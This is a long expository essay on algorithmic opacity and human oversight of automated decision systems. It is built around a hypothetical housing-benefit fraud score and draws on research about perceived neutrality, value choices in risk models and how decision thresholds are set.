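# Opacity and the appearance of objectivity in black-box decision systems: is transparency a precondition for oversight?

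## What is a black-box decision system, and what makes it opaque?

A black-box decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about people and whose workings are hidden from those who use it, supervise it or are affected by it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, lists eligibility checks for social benefits, medical diagnosis, recruitment and credit approval as typical uses. Such systems usually compute a score for each person, and a score above a set threshold triggers an action. Some use machine learning, in which software derives a rule from past data. Others follow rules written by officials, which may be just as opaque to outsiders.

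Opacity is what makes a system a black box, and it comes in degrees. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that opacity depends on the user as well as the system. A model that its engineer can follow may be opaque to the clerk who works with it.

### A benefit-fraud score

Suppose a city pays housing benefit to 50,000 households and wants to find the few that claim it fraudulently. It has the files of 8,000 past investigations, each of which ended in a finding of fraud or no fraud. A software company feeds these files into a learning program, along with some sixty facts about each household, such as income, changes of address, late forms and gaps in employment. The program searches for the combination of facts that best separates the fraud files from the rest. It produces a model, a formula that turns the sixty facts about any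 household into an estimated probability of fraud.

Every month the city runs the model over all 50,000 households. It has set the threshold at 0.80, and this month 600 households score above it. One is the household of a woman who has moved three times in two years and whose wages change from month to month. Her score is 0.83. A caseworker opens her file, sees the number next to the words "high risk", and either confirms the flag, which starts an investigation, or dismisses it. In the EU AI Act's terms, the software company is the system's provider and the city is its deployer.

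The caseworker cannot tell how sixty facts became 0.83. There are several possible reasons for that, and they call for different responses.

### Three sources of opacity

Discussions of opacity usually start with the sociologist Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*, which distinguishes three kinds: deliberate secrecy, readers' lack of technical skill, and the scale and form of learned models. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), she separated them because she held that one must recognize the kind of opacity to find the measure that could prevent harm.

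Secrecy is the simplest kind of opacity. The software company's contract may forbid the city to reveal which sixty facts the model uses, or the city itself may refuse because it fears that fraudsters would adapt. Systems that don't use machine learning can also be secret. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) describes New York City's school admissions lottery, which combines priority rules with random numbers out of parents' view. Officials cite trade secrecy and the risk that parents would game the system. Disclosure remedies secrecy, and a contract, a statute or a court can compel it.

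Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure leads to harmful gaming only if four conditions hold together. The system must rely on imperfect proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what the office wants to know; people must be able to change the facts in question; the change must be easy for them; and it must improve their result without making them more deserving of it. A fraudster who learns that late forms count can post them on time, but she cannot undo three past moves, so the city risks little by revealing that moves count. Trade secrecy is also a weak objection where a city orders a system to its own specification, since the price already covers development. The objection is stronger for a product that the company sells off the shelf to many cities.

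Suppose the city publishes everything, including the code. This would not help the caseworker or the woman with the score of 0.83, because neither of them reads code. Burrell calls this technical illiteracy, and more disclosure does not fix it. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) proposes better education in computational thinking and independent experts who can advise the people affected. The experts seem like more realistic help for someone who has received a letter from the fraud office.

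An expert may also be unable to explain the score. Suppose the model consists of 500 decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the household, and the score is the average of their results. A statistician with full access can recompute 0.83 exactly, but she can't give a reason for it that a person could weigh, because no short statement about moves or wages sums up 500 trees. Burrell, in a passage quoted in *Data over dialogue* (2025), attributes the problem to a mismatch between optimization over very many variables and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

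Two remedies have been proposed for this last kind of opacity. *The Tyranny of Data?* recommends models that people can interpret, even if they are somewhat less accurate. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) instead proposes building systems that explain themselves. It expects this to help people who lack technical skill too, but considers secrecy harder to solve and sometimes not worth solving. The choice between the remedies depends partly on how much accuracy a simpler model loses. Cofone and Strandburg say the loss is often very small, citing a 2022 study of public-policy models by Andrew Bell and colleagues. They add that the decision-maker picks the type of model, so a city that says its model is too complex to explain chose that complexity. Even with a complex model, the city can disclose what data the model learned from, what the company designed it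 to predict, and how often it errs.

In practice, one kind of opacity can hide another. Secrecy can hide the fact that nobody in the office could read the code, and a lack of readers can hide the fact that reading the code would not have explained much. The kinds also overlap. A competent engineer may fail to follow a model simply because it has too many connections to inspect, a problem that doesn't fit neatly under either illiteracy or the mathematics. Later work divides opacity differently. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025), for instance, keeps a "shallow" opacity that stems from power and a "standard" one that stems from the method of processing, and adds a "deep" opacity that concerns the information in the data and what new methods or additional data might yet do with it. For the fraud score, Burrell's division is enough, because each of her kinds requires a different person to act: a lawyer,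 a teacher or adviser, or a model-builder.

### Transparency, explanation and interpretability

People often use "transparency", "explanation" and "interpretability" as synonyms, which causes some of the disagreements about black boxes. Transparency means that a stated audience can get understandable information about a system's design, operation or results. An explanation is an account of why the system gave a particular output, and it may come from the system, a separate method or a person. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. An example is a points table that adds two points for every move in the past two years and one for every late form, and triggers an investigation at seven points.

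Transparency, explanation and interpretability can each exist without the others. The city could publish how often its score flags innocent households, which is transparency, but the woman would still not know why she scored 0.83. It could send her a letter that names her three moves as the main reason and keep everything else secret, which would give her an explanation she couldn't check. Or it could replace the 500 trees with the points table and keep the table secret. The model would then be interpretable, but the system would be as opaque as before to everyone outside the office.

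NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the voluntary framework for managing AI risks that the US standards agency published in 2023, draws these distinctions a little differently. It uses transparency for what happened in a system, explainability for how the system reached a decision, and interpretability for why, including what the output means to the user. Interpretability in this sense is a weaker property than having an interpretable model, because a user might be able to make sense of an output even when the model is very complicated. NIST also says the value of transparency depends on its audience, so the information should suit the recipient's role and knowledge.

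### Who could oversee the score

Human oversight, in the broad sense, is people's ability to notice that a system is going wrong, to object, and to get its output or design changed. The EDPS uses a narrower definition, in which at least one human operator monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The overseer is the person who reviews individual outputs and may override them.

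Putting a person in that role does not guarantee oversight. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person whose approval the process needs to produce a decision from one who can correct a process that would run without her. On this account, only the second person exercises oversight, and only if she has the preparation and the means to reduce the system's risks substantially. A caseworker whose signature is required to start any investigation is a necessary part of the process, but she is not overseeing it if she signs all 600 flags unread. One cause of such signing is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience.

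Partly for this reason, Baum and Laux recommend oversight at several levels, with some people watching single decisions and others watching patterns. The fraud score has four candidate overseers, who can do very different things with information.

The caseworker sees one file at a time, before the investigation begins, and only she can stop a mistake before it reaches anyone. It would help her to know how reliable the score is, to have a reason she can check against the file, and to be warned when a case does not fit. The EDPS gives nearly the same example, in which a welfare system should recognize when income records conflict with declared income and hand the case to a human. This information will not help her much, though, if she fears being blamed for overriding a score that later proves right, or feels unqualified to dispute it.

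A regulator or auditor can find problems by checking many cases together that no single file would reveal. Suppose investigators look into all 600 flagged households and find fraud in 150. If a score above 0.80 meant at least an 80% chance of fraud, as it appears to, they should have found about 480 cases or more. The auditor now knows, without opening the model, that something is badly wrong with it, perhaps because the 8,000 files it was trained on concerned households that someone already suspected. Cofone and Strandburg would require every deployer to first disclose its rates of false alarms and missed cases, for the whole population and for groups within it, and the distribution of decisions across groups. Disclosing these figures does not endanger trade secrets or help anyone cheat, and a city that cannot produce them gives the regulator a reason to worry. To find the cause of a bad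 pattern, auditors need more information, including the data, the code and the details of how the company built the system.

Expert advisers are of limited use if they have no authority over the system. When the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set school grades in 2020, about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

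A court normally gets involved late, when someone brings a case. It can order the company to hand over material it would rather keep secret, a power the others may lack. Secrecy is less of an obstacle than it seems, since a judge can examine the material in private or restrict it to the parties' lawyers and experts. To test whether the city acted lawfully, the court needs a record of which rule the city applied, what data it used, and who decided.

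The woman with the score of 0.83 has the least power but some of the best information. She knows why she moved, and she would spot at once that the city had recorded somebody else's address as hers. To use that knowledge, she has to learn that a score exists, which people in her position often do not, and then which data and reasons led to the flag. She and an auditor need different information, since five hundred decision trees would be useless to her and her letter would be of little use to him.

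### Where the debate began

The demand for openness predates modern machine learning. It began in the 1970s with the rise of automated scoring for consumer credit, where a lender compares an applicant with past borrowers much as the city compares households with past investigations. An applicant could be refused a loan because of a score without being able to check how it was produced. In *The Scored Society* (2014), the law professors Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale were still making that complaint. They argued, in a passage that Cofone and Strandburg quote, that opaque scoring makes it hard for people who feel wronged, "and quite possibly are", to press their case. They wanted the US Federal Trade Commission to have access to credit-scoring systems, with regular audits, and thought that independent experts could review the code even if the public never saw it.

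Pasquale broadened this criticism in *The Black Box Society* (2015). The title refers both to a device that records everything, like the one in an aircraft, and to a system whose inner workings nobody can see. He argued that companies and governments constantly record people who cannot find out where their data go or how anyone uses them. He compared this to a one-way mirror. The book examines the problem in reputation, search engines and finance, and describes how scoring methods from credit reporting had spread to employment, medicine and policing, where fewer rules applied. Pasquale called for rights to inspect and correct one's data, for disclosure that varies in depth and timing, and for humans to take back some decisions. Reviewers praised the book's range but doubted parts of its diagnosis. Alan Rubel, in *Business Ethics Quarterly*, asked whether the black boxes of search, finance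 and reputation have anything in common besides being obscure, and why transparency should matter equally in each.

Many people now take for granted the following argument from this literature. Scoring systems contain value choices, which are design decisions that evidence alone cannot settle because they rank some people's interests against others'. Opacity hides those choices, so a score of 0.83 looks like an instrument reading. Nobody can oversee a choice they cannot see, so oversight is impossible until the system is transparent. NIST states the conclusion as "Accountability presupposes transparency", and similar reasoning led European lawmakers to include transparency duties in Article 13 of the AI Act. The weakest step seems to be the one from "hidden" to "impossible to oversee". The auditor with the 150 frauds out of 600 had seen no part of the model, yet she knew enough to demand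 that the city stop using it.

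## Why do calculated decisions look neutral, and do people see them that way?

Critics of black-box systems hold that a score of 0.83 looks as objective as an instrument reading because nobody can see how the city arrived at it. They are claiming both that people see calculated decisions as neutral and that opacity is the reason. Historians have a good account of why officials like to present their decisions as calculations, but experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the public sees such decisions as neutral.

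### Why officials turn to calculation

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials adopt rules and numbers when other people distrust their personal judgment. In a later essay on the book, he says this has little to do with blind faith in calculation. Even an admired expert may prefer a simple rule during a controversy, because the rule makes it harder for critics to accuse her of steering the analysis toward the result she wanted.

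Porter's main example is the American government engineers who planned canals and dams. They had firm ideas about where waterworks belonged, and political bargaining had always been part of the planning. When the New Deal greatly expanded such projects in the 1930s, critics and competitors challenged how the engineers chose among them. The engineers answered that they chose only by calculating costs and benefits. Porter calls this a pose, since they had come to the method reluctantly. But once they announced this standard, their opponents could hold them to it in public hearings and lawsuits. The engineers then had to turn makeshift calculations into a formal procedure, which later admirers took as a model of rational planning.

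A city that uses a fraud score is in a similar position to the engineers. Caseworkers who chose households to investigate on a hunch would eventually be accused of prejudice, but with a score they can point to it in their defense. The engineers' numbers protected them too, but opponents could dispute the sums at a hearing. When the score is secret, the office has the same protection and critics have little they can dispute.

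### Mechanical objectivity

The historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison have traced a related ideal they call mechanical objectivity, in which scientists try to keep their own will out of the result by following a fixed procedure. Galison's *Algorists Dream of Objectivity* tells the history through scientific atlases, the picture books that showed researchers the standard objects of their field. Illustrators in the 18th century corrected the flaws of a particular skeleton or plant to show the ideal type. From about the 1830s, scientists began to take pride in leaving the flaws in. They printed the yellow fringe at the edge of a microscope image even though they knew it came from the lens.

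This protected scientists from seeing what their theories led them to expect, but a medical student could learn less from a blurry black-and-white photograph than from an artist's drawing. From the 1930s on, scientists in several fields also found that fixed rules did worse than trained people. No procedure could sort the spectra of stars as accurately as an experienced observer, and early frequency analysis of brain-wave recordings was not as good as the readings of trained doctors. Scientists began to accept judgment again, as a skill that people could learn on a course.

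Galison sees the older ideal of mechanical objectivity in present-day enthusiasm for algorithms. He uses the word "algorist" for someone who thinks that any human judgment violates objectivity. One of his examples is a 1996 review by the psychologists William Grove and Paul Meehl, who compared expert judgment with formulas and statistical tables in 136 studies of prediction, from criminal sentencing to psychiatry. The formal method was at least as accurate in 128 of them, and Grove and Meehl concluded that withholding it was immoral. Galison does not dispute the count, but he objects that mechanical objectivity is one virtue among several and can conflict with the others. When a court relies on secret commercial software, for instance, the defense cannot examine the evidence. He compares this to physicists after the Second World War who recorded particles on film made by Kodak and Ilford.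 The companies kept the film's composition secret, so the physicists could never be fully confident that they understood what they were measuring.

Mechanical objectivity, then, guarantees that the person applying a rule does not bend it, but the rule itself can still be bad. The fraud model gives 0.83 to every household with the same sixty facts, whatever the caseworker's mood or opinion of the family. That is an advantage over two caseworkers who would treat the same file differently. But a hiring program that takes points off every résumé that names a women's college is also consistent, and it treats women unfairly. Somebody still has to choose which facts the rule counts and how much weight each one gets. Fred Benenson, a former head of data at the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, coined the term "mathwashing" for the habit of presenting such choices as objective because mathematics was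 involved.

### Experiments in which algorithms get off lightly

Many people seem to assume that a system that applies the same rule to everyone is fair to everyone. Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found that people were less likely to see bias in a decision with unequal results for women or racial minorities when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person. Participants expected equal treatment from an algorithm because they believed it ignores individual characteristics and applies its rules blindly. Members of stigmatized groups showed the same pattern. Participants were also less willing to act against the possible discrimination when an algorithm had made the decision. Jago and Laurin (2022) similarly found in seven studies that participants assumed algorithms discriminate less than people because they are more accurate and less emotional. Those who feared discrimination against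 themselves became more interested in having an algorithm evaluate them.

The most detailed evidence comes from Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*. They ran eight experiments with more than 3,900 participants from the United States, Canada and Norway. In the basic scenario, an imaginary software company hires almost no women. An audit traces this to the first stage of hiring, where each application gets between one and five stars. Some participants read that an algorithm had systematically given women fewer stars, and the others read the same about a human recruiter. All participants then rated statements from 0 to 100. The table gives average ratings from three of the experiments, which had 230, 770 and 225 participants after exclusions. The effect size d is the difference between the two averages in standard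 deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| What participants rated | Human recruiter | Algorithm | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ratings were discriminatory | 89 | 80 | 0.41 |
| The recruiter or algorithm is objective | 25 | 51 | 1.04 |
| The recruiter or algorithm is prejudiced | 72 | 54 | 0.69 |
| Participant's own moral outrage | 73 | 61 | 0.42 |
| The company is liable for intentional discrimination | 67 | 49 | 0.61 |

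Bigman and colleagues attribute the lower outrage to perceived motive. People assume that a recruiter who marks women down dislikes women, but they are less likely to assume this of a program. When the researchers controlled for ratings of prejudice, the difference in outrage disappeared.

The gap in perceived objectivity is the largest in the table, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants rated the algorithm as more objective than a recruiter whose bias an audit had just exposed, but its rating of 51 is the middle of the scale, so they did not think it was objective. Two of the three statements behind the rating, that the algorithm "is data-driven" and "relies on facts", also come close to describing what any such software does. Participants still rated the algorithm 80 out of 100 for discrimination, so they had noticed the problem, and most were angry about it, though less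 angry than they would have been at a person.

Participants may also have had a sensible reason for their answers about liability. They learned that the lawsuit required proof of discriminatory intent, and someone who doubts that software can intend anything might reasonably hesitate. US employment law also allows claims over unjustified unequal effects without proof of intent, but the experiment did not ask about those. Bigman and colleagues say they are not calling the lower outrage irrational.

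The effect on outrage is probably real, but its size varies a lot. In the experiment behind the table's outrage figures, the first 240 participants showed no statistically significant difference, so the researchers publicly registered a plan to enlarge the sample to about 800. In further experiments on race, age and gender, the effect size d ranged from 0.26 to 0.80. The smallest value came from the largest sample, about 1,500 people chosen to resemble the British population. In that sample, the effect was clear among men but only borderline among women, the group that had been discriminated against.

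An experiment with 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies suggests that understanding the technology does not make people harder to reassure. They too were less outraged by a biased program than by a biased recruiter (d = 0.34), and the gap was wider among those who said they knew more about AI. However, this was the only one of the eight experiments that the researchers had not registered in advance, and participants rated their own knowledge.

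### Language models

Research on the apparent neutrality of chatbots is newer and less direct. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reviews studies in which people see AI systems as more objective and impartial than humans, including medical decision aids that reproduce biases in their training data. It argues that chatbots strengthen this impression by writing in an encyclopedic tone and referring to "studies" or "research". Users may then mistake an answer for scientific consensus, even on moral and political questions, where no single neutral position exists. This account is plausible, but the paper doesn't test whether the writing style causes the impression.

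*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared people's behavior in a preregistered experiment, in which participants talked either to an AI or to what they believed was a person. Those who talked to the AI were more inclined to treat it as an oracle, a source of answers to subjective personal questions. They may have done so because they expected AI to be more objective, but people who saw AI as warmer also used it more in this way, and people usually look for warmth in a friend rather than in an instrument.

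Some evidence also suggests that an AI can seem impartial when it is not. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) studied chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. In written comments, some participants praised the AI they had used as objective or unbiased. The count of these comments was exploratory, since it missed anyone who had the same impression but didn't mention it.

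### Experiments in which algorithms get harsher treatment

A second body of research found almost the reverse. People often reject advice from an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a human's, especially after they have seen it make a mistake. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. The opposite, preferring an algorithm's advice to a person's, is called algorithm appreciation. Which one appears depends partly on the task. The literature review in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) reports that people think algorithms are more reliable for tasks that seem objective, and trust them less to detect humor or plan a wedding.

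Min Kyung Lee found the same for fairness in *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018), an experiment on decisions that managers make about workers. Participants judged an algorithm to be as fair as a human manager at assigning and scheduling work, which they saw as mechanical tasks. They judged it less fair, and trusted it less, at hiring and evaluating performance, which they thought needed human judgment. Much of their objection was to using an algorithm at all, whatever it decided.

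This leaves open whether people would still object if they could see that the algorithm did exactly as well as a person. To find out, Mok and colleagues showed 179 people in the United States the same ten loan applicants, each with an estimate of the chance that the applicant would repay. Some participants read that a "credit analyst" had made the estimates, and others that a "statistical model" had. After each case, they learned whether the applicant had repaid. Everyone saw four good borrowers wrongly rated as bad risks. For about half of the participants, all four were women; the rest saw two women and two men.

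The estimates were the same, but participants rated the model as less fair than the analyst (d = 0.33), less accurate (0.27) and harder to understand (0.41), and they were less willing to have their own bank use it (0.53). Their views of the two did not differ significantly until they saw the first error. The difference then appeared mainly among participants for whom that error was part of the pattern against women. By the end, they viewed a biased analyst about as favorably as an unbiased model. In written comments, participants called the biased model sexist, but two who had watched the biased analyst called the analyst fair.

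People judged a biased algorithm less harshly than a biased person in Bigman's experiments but more harshly in Mok's, partly because the researchers asked about different things. Bigman and colleagues mostly measured people's anger and the motives they assumed, while Mok and colleagues asked whether the estimates were fair and good enough to use. A person can believe that a program bears no ill will toward women and still think a bank shouldn't use it.

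Bigman's own data show both attitudes. In one experiment, participants rated their anger at a company before and after learning of its discrimination. Beforehand, they were angrier at a company that screened résumés with an algorithm (24 out of 100) than at one that used a recruiter (11). The news raised anger less at the company using the algorithm, but the final levels did not differ significantly (64 for the algorithm, 60 for the recruiter). Using an algorithm did not spare the company blame, because people had disliked the algorithm from the start.

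In another experiment, participants gave a company less credit for hiring unusually many women when an algorithm was responsible (42 against 51). This makes more sense if people think algorithms have no motives, good or bad, than if they think algorithms are especially good judges. That lack of motives may be what most people mean by neutrality.

This does not fully resolve the conflict. Participants in one study called the algorithm less discriminatory than a person, while those in the other called it less fair. It may matter that Bigman's participants read a summary of the discrimination, whereas those in Toronto watched it happen one applicant at a time. The Toronto sample was also small.

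Surveys do not suggest that people assume algorithms are neutral. In a 2018 Pew survey of 4,594 US adults, cited in *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 2026), 45% of Black respondents and 25% of White respondents considered algorithms for financial decisions unfair. For criminal justice algorithms, the figures were 61% and 49%. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and found that people tend to support it where it adds to human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, and are more skeptical where they think it replaces judgment or threatens their rights. A fraud score that triggers investigations seems to be one of the uses they are more skeptical of.

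### Does opacity create the appearance of neutrality?

Most of these experiments compare a machine with a person, which tells us little about opacity because the person is opaque too. Nobody can look inside a recruiter's head to see why she gave an application two stars. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues point out in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that the ambiguity of human decisions often makes it hard for courts to establish whether anyone has discriminated. They think algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect, provided the law imposes suitable requirements.

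People may not notice how little they know about human decisions. People tend to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do, which psychologists call the "illusion of explanatory depth." Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) proposed that this illusion extends to decision-making. That would help explain why participants in Toronto found the analyst easier to understand than the model, even though they saw the same information about both and received no explanation from either.

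A proper test would keep the algorithm the same and vary only what people know about how it works. Such tests are scarce. Only 12.4% of the studies Biały and colleagues reviewed used survey experiments of any kind. But a few experiments have varied part of what people know.

Bigman and colleagues described a biased hiring algorithm to participants and told some of them who had programmed it. When the programmers came from a company known for treating women badly, outrage was 5.8 on a seven-point scale, the same as toward a human recruiter. It was 5.5 when participants were told nothing about the programmers, and 5.0 when the programmers came from a company that women had founded and that paid men and women equally. The algorithm had treated female applicants the same way each time, so a true and flattering fact about its makers would have protected it from some criticism. A provider that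 can decide what to disclose will presumably choose such facts.

Sarial-Abi and Giannetti varied the stated cause of the discrimination, and their participants belonged to the groups that it harmed. Participants reacted more negatively to the company when the cause was unrepresentative training data or a proxy for race, such as a ZIP code, but not when it was a statistical rule based on historical facts about the group. The researchers' explanation is that using a proxy looks like a human habit of sorting people into categories, whereas the statistical rule still looks like neutral data processing. If so, a statistical rule could still look neutral even when it is fully disclosed.

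Lima and colleagues (2025), in *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, told some of their 716 participants that hiring algorithms learn from past human decisions and can perpetuate the biases in them. This information did not change participants' views. But information about injustice in past hiring made participants from historically advantaged groups more critical of discriminatory algorithms and those from disadvantaged groups more positive about them.

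There is also some evidence that opacity makes a system look worse. Mok and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people judged predictions they couldn't interpret to be less just, and possibly less fair, than ones they could follow. A city that hides its formula may therefore arouse suspicion rather than the awe critics expect.

On this evidence, the claim that opacity makes a score look objective is unproven and, as a general claim, probably wrong. People's belief that algorithms follow rules and have no motives better explains the milder reactions, and that belief doesn't depend on whether anyone can read the rules. Opponents could dispute the calculations of Porter's engineers in public, yet the engineers' method still gained authority. If the city replaced its secret model with a published points table, the table might look as neutral as a score of 0.83 does now.

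The experiments do not show whether opacity keeps people from discovering discrimination. Bigman and colleagues told their participants that women had received lower ratings, and the Toronto participants saw each outcome within minutes. The woman with the score of 0.83 has no such information, so even if she thought the city's software was unfair, she would have no way to find out that her three moves had counted against her.

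## Where are the value choices in a scoring system?

Before the software company could score anyone at 0.83, it had to decide what to predict, which records to treat as true, and which facts about a household to use. Someone also had to set the threshold, decide what equal treatment of different groups would mean, and pick one of many models that were about equally accurate. Each of these decisions is at least partly a value choice.

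Eaglin's *Constructing Recidivism Risk* describes similar decisions in the tools that courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. She argues that these decisions require normative judgments about accuracy, equality and the purpose of punishment, and that developers currently make those judgments in the absence of law.

### What to predict

The city used the sixty facts to look for fraud. It could have used the same facts to find households that claim less than they are legally entitled to, or people likely to make an honest mistake on the next form. *Interventions over Predictions* (2017) likewise argues that the core ethical debate about risk assessment in criminal justice concerns its purpose more than its bias or accuracy.

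Even a city that is sure it wants to find fraud has to train its model on something its staff have recorded, such as a finding of fraud or the amount of money recovered, rather than on fraud itself. A model that predicts findings treats a $50 overclaim and a $20,000 one alike, while one that predicts money recovered will send investigators to large families with high rents.

A case from American hospitals shows how much this choice can matter. Health systems use risk scores to pick patients for programs that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a widely used commercial product of this kind. Its developer had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.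 They do on average, but at the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated about $1,801 less in medical costs per year than White patients, partly because they had more trouble getting care. Black patients were therefore sicker than White patients with the same score.

Obermeyer and colleagues measured the gap among 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for its program if their score was above the 97th percentile. At that cutoff, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The Black share of the selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

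Two common checks would have missed the problem, because the developer had left race out of the inputs and the cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, actual costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* says cost would have passed a conventional validity test as a reliable measure, although it is not an ethically adequate stand-in for need when access to care is unequal.

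Choosing to predict cost was a value choice because the program was meant both to help the sickest patients and to save money. Cost is a sensible target for saving money, but the data showed that it is a poor proxy for sickness. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same data to predict total costs, avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1%, 21.0% and 26.7% of the highest-risk group respectively. The highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all spending under the total-cost model, against 12.1% under the chronic-conditions model. The first model was better at finding expensive patients and the second at finding sick ones, so someone had to decide which aim mattered more to the hospital.

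The manufacturer confirmed the result on its own data for 3.7 million patients, in which Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried a different target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

### Which records count as true

Investigators decided whether to label each of the city's 8,000 files "fraud" or "no fraud". Some may have called a careless mistake fraud, and others may have closed a suspicious case because they ran out of time. The files also cover only households that someone suspected.

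Criminal justice tools have the same problem. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend. Some other tools count any new arrest as reoffending. Arrest records are easy to collect, but an arrest doesn't establish guilt, and police arrest members of some groups more often than others. A return to prison is also an unreliable measure of reoffending, because courts can be so slow that someone finishes one sentence and goes back to prison for a crime committed before it.

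Catalonia counts people as reoffenders if they receive a new prison sentence and begin serving it within five years of release. Singh and Castillo worked with sentencing researchers at the Catalan justice department through several rounds of corrections to turn the legal rules into a program that labels past releases. The resulting labels are more defensible than a list of arrests because they do not treat unproven accusations as reoffending. However, they also leave out crimes that nobody reported and those that led only to a fine, so some reoffenders are counted as successes.

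In *Why We Need Accountable Algorithms* (Cato Unbound, 2017), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil describes a bad assumption about records in the Australian welfare system. The government's software calculated overpayments as if everyone earned a steady income throughout the year. Letters demanding an explanation or repayment rose from 20,000 a year to 20,000 a month. A household like that of the woman with the 0.83 score, whose wages change every month, would have been especially likely to get one by mistake.

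### Which facts to use

Suppose households that move often do appear more often in the fraud files. People also move because a landlord evicts them or to leave a violent partner. If the company drops changes of address from the model, the city may miss a few more frauds, but the woman's three moves will no longer count against her. The company can estimate how many more frauds the city would miss, but it can't calculate whether the trade-off is fair.

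Many designers try to avoid such questions by removing only sensitive characteristics, such as race or sex. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, point out that most of the remaining data also reflect past unfairness. A defendant's number of previous offenses, for instance, partly depends on whom the police chose to watch. A designer who removed all such data might have none left. Agencies also know more about some people than others. O'Neil notes that a family's file is likely to be much thicker if the family is poor, or has been homeless or on welfare, and only recorded facts can count against people in a model.

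Accuracy is often not enough to decide which facts a model should use. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for every applicant in the data, although gender influenced one and the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. Adding facts can also make a model worse without anyone noticing. If investigators treated late forms as a sign of bad faith, late forms will help predict their findings even if lateness has nothing to do with fraud. Including them then raises the model's measured accuracy but makes it worse at finding real fraud. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the hospital case to study how a flawed target interacts in this way with the choice of risk factors.

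A designer can also restrict how a fact counts. Singh and Castillo allowed only models in which progress in rehabilitation never raises a prisoner's risk score. Without that rule, a machine-learning model might give prisoners higher scores for taking a course because staff had mostly sent difficult prisoners to it. The rule matches what prison staff expect of a risk score. It also prevents prisoners from getting a higher score for doing what the prison asks, which would be a good reason to adopt it even if it made the scores somewhat less accurate.

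### Where to put the threshold

The threshold is the clearest value choice because one can work out what it implies. Let q be a household's probability of fraud, c_FP the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a missed fraud. If the city flags the household, there is a probability of 1 − q that it has flagged an honest one, so the expected cost is (1 − q) × c_FP. If the city leaves it alone, the expected cost is q × c_FN. Flagging is the less costly option when

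q × c_FN > (1 − q) × c_FP,

which, after moving all the terms with q to one side, becomes

q > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If a missed fraud is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1+4), or 0.2. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a missed fraud, the threshold is 9/(9+1), or 0.9. The city's threshold of 0.80 implies that a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed fraud. At 0.9, the woman's score of 0.83 would not have triggered an investigation. Whether she faces one therefore depends on how bad the city thinks it is to investigate an honest family, compared with missing a fraud.

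The formula makes several simplifying assumptions, including that correct decisions have no downside and that false alarms are equally bad for everyone. An investigation may take an afternoon from a family with savings, but the woman could lose her home if the city stops her payments while it investigates.

It also assumes that the probabilities are right. The city's were wrong, since investigators found fraud in only 150 of the 600 flagged households, or 25%. Investigating these households is worthwhile on average only if a missed fraud is more than three times as bad as a false alarm. The city had set a threshold that suits someone very worried about false alarms but, without anyone having to decide this, ended up with a system that suits someone much more worried about missed frauds.

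The city might reply that it never thought about costs and picked 0.80 because it has enough staff for 600 investigations a month. In that case its staffing budget set the threshold. The trade-off is the same, but the people who made it may not have known they were making it.

O'Neil met a group in California that was building a model to decide which reports of child abuse deserve a visit from a caseworker. If the model wrongly flags a family, the authorities might take a child away for no reason. If it misses a case of abuse, a child might stay in danger. She says the group can't train its model without deciding how many false positives it would accept to avoid one false negative. In her view, data scientists should translate society's answer into code rather than supply their own.

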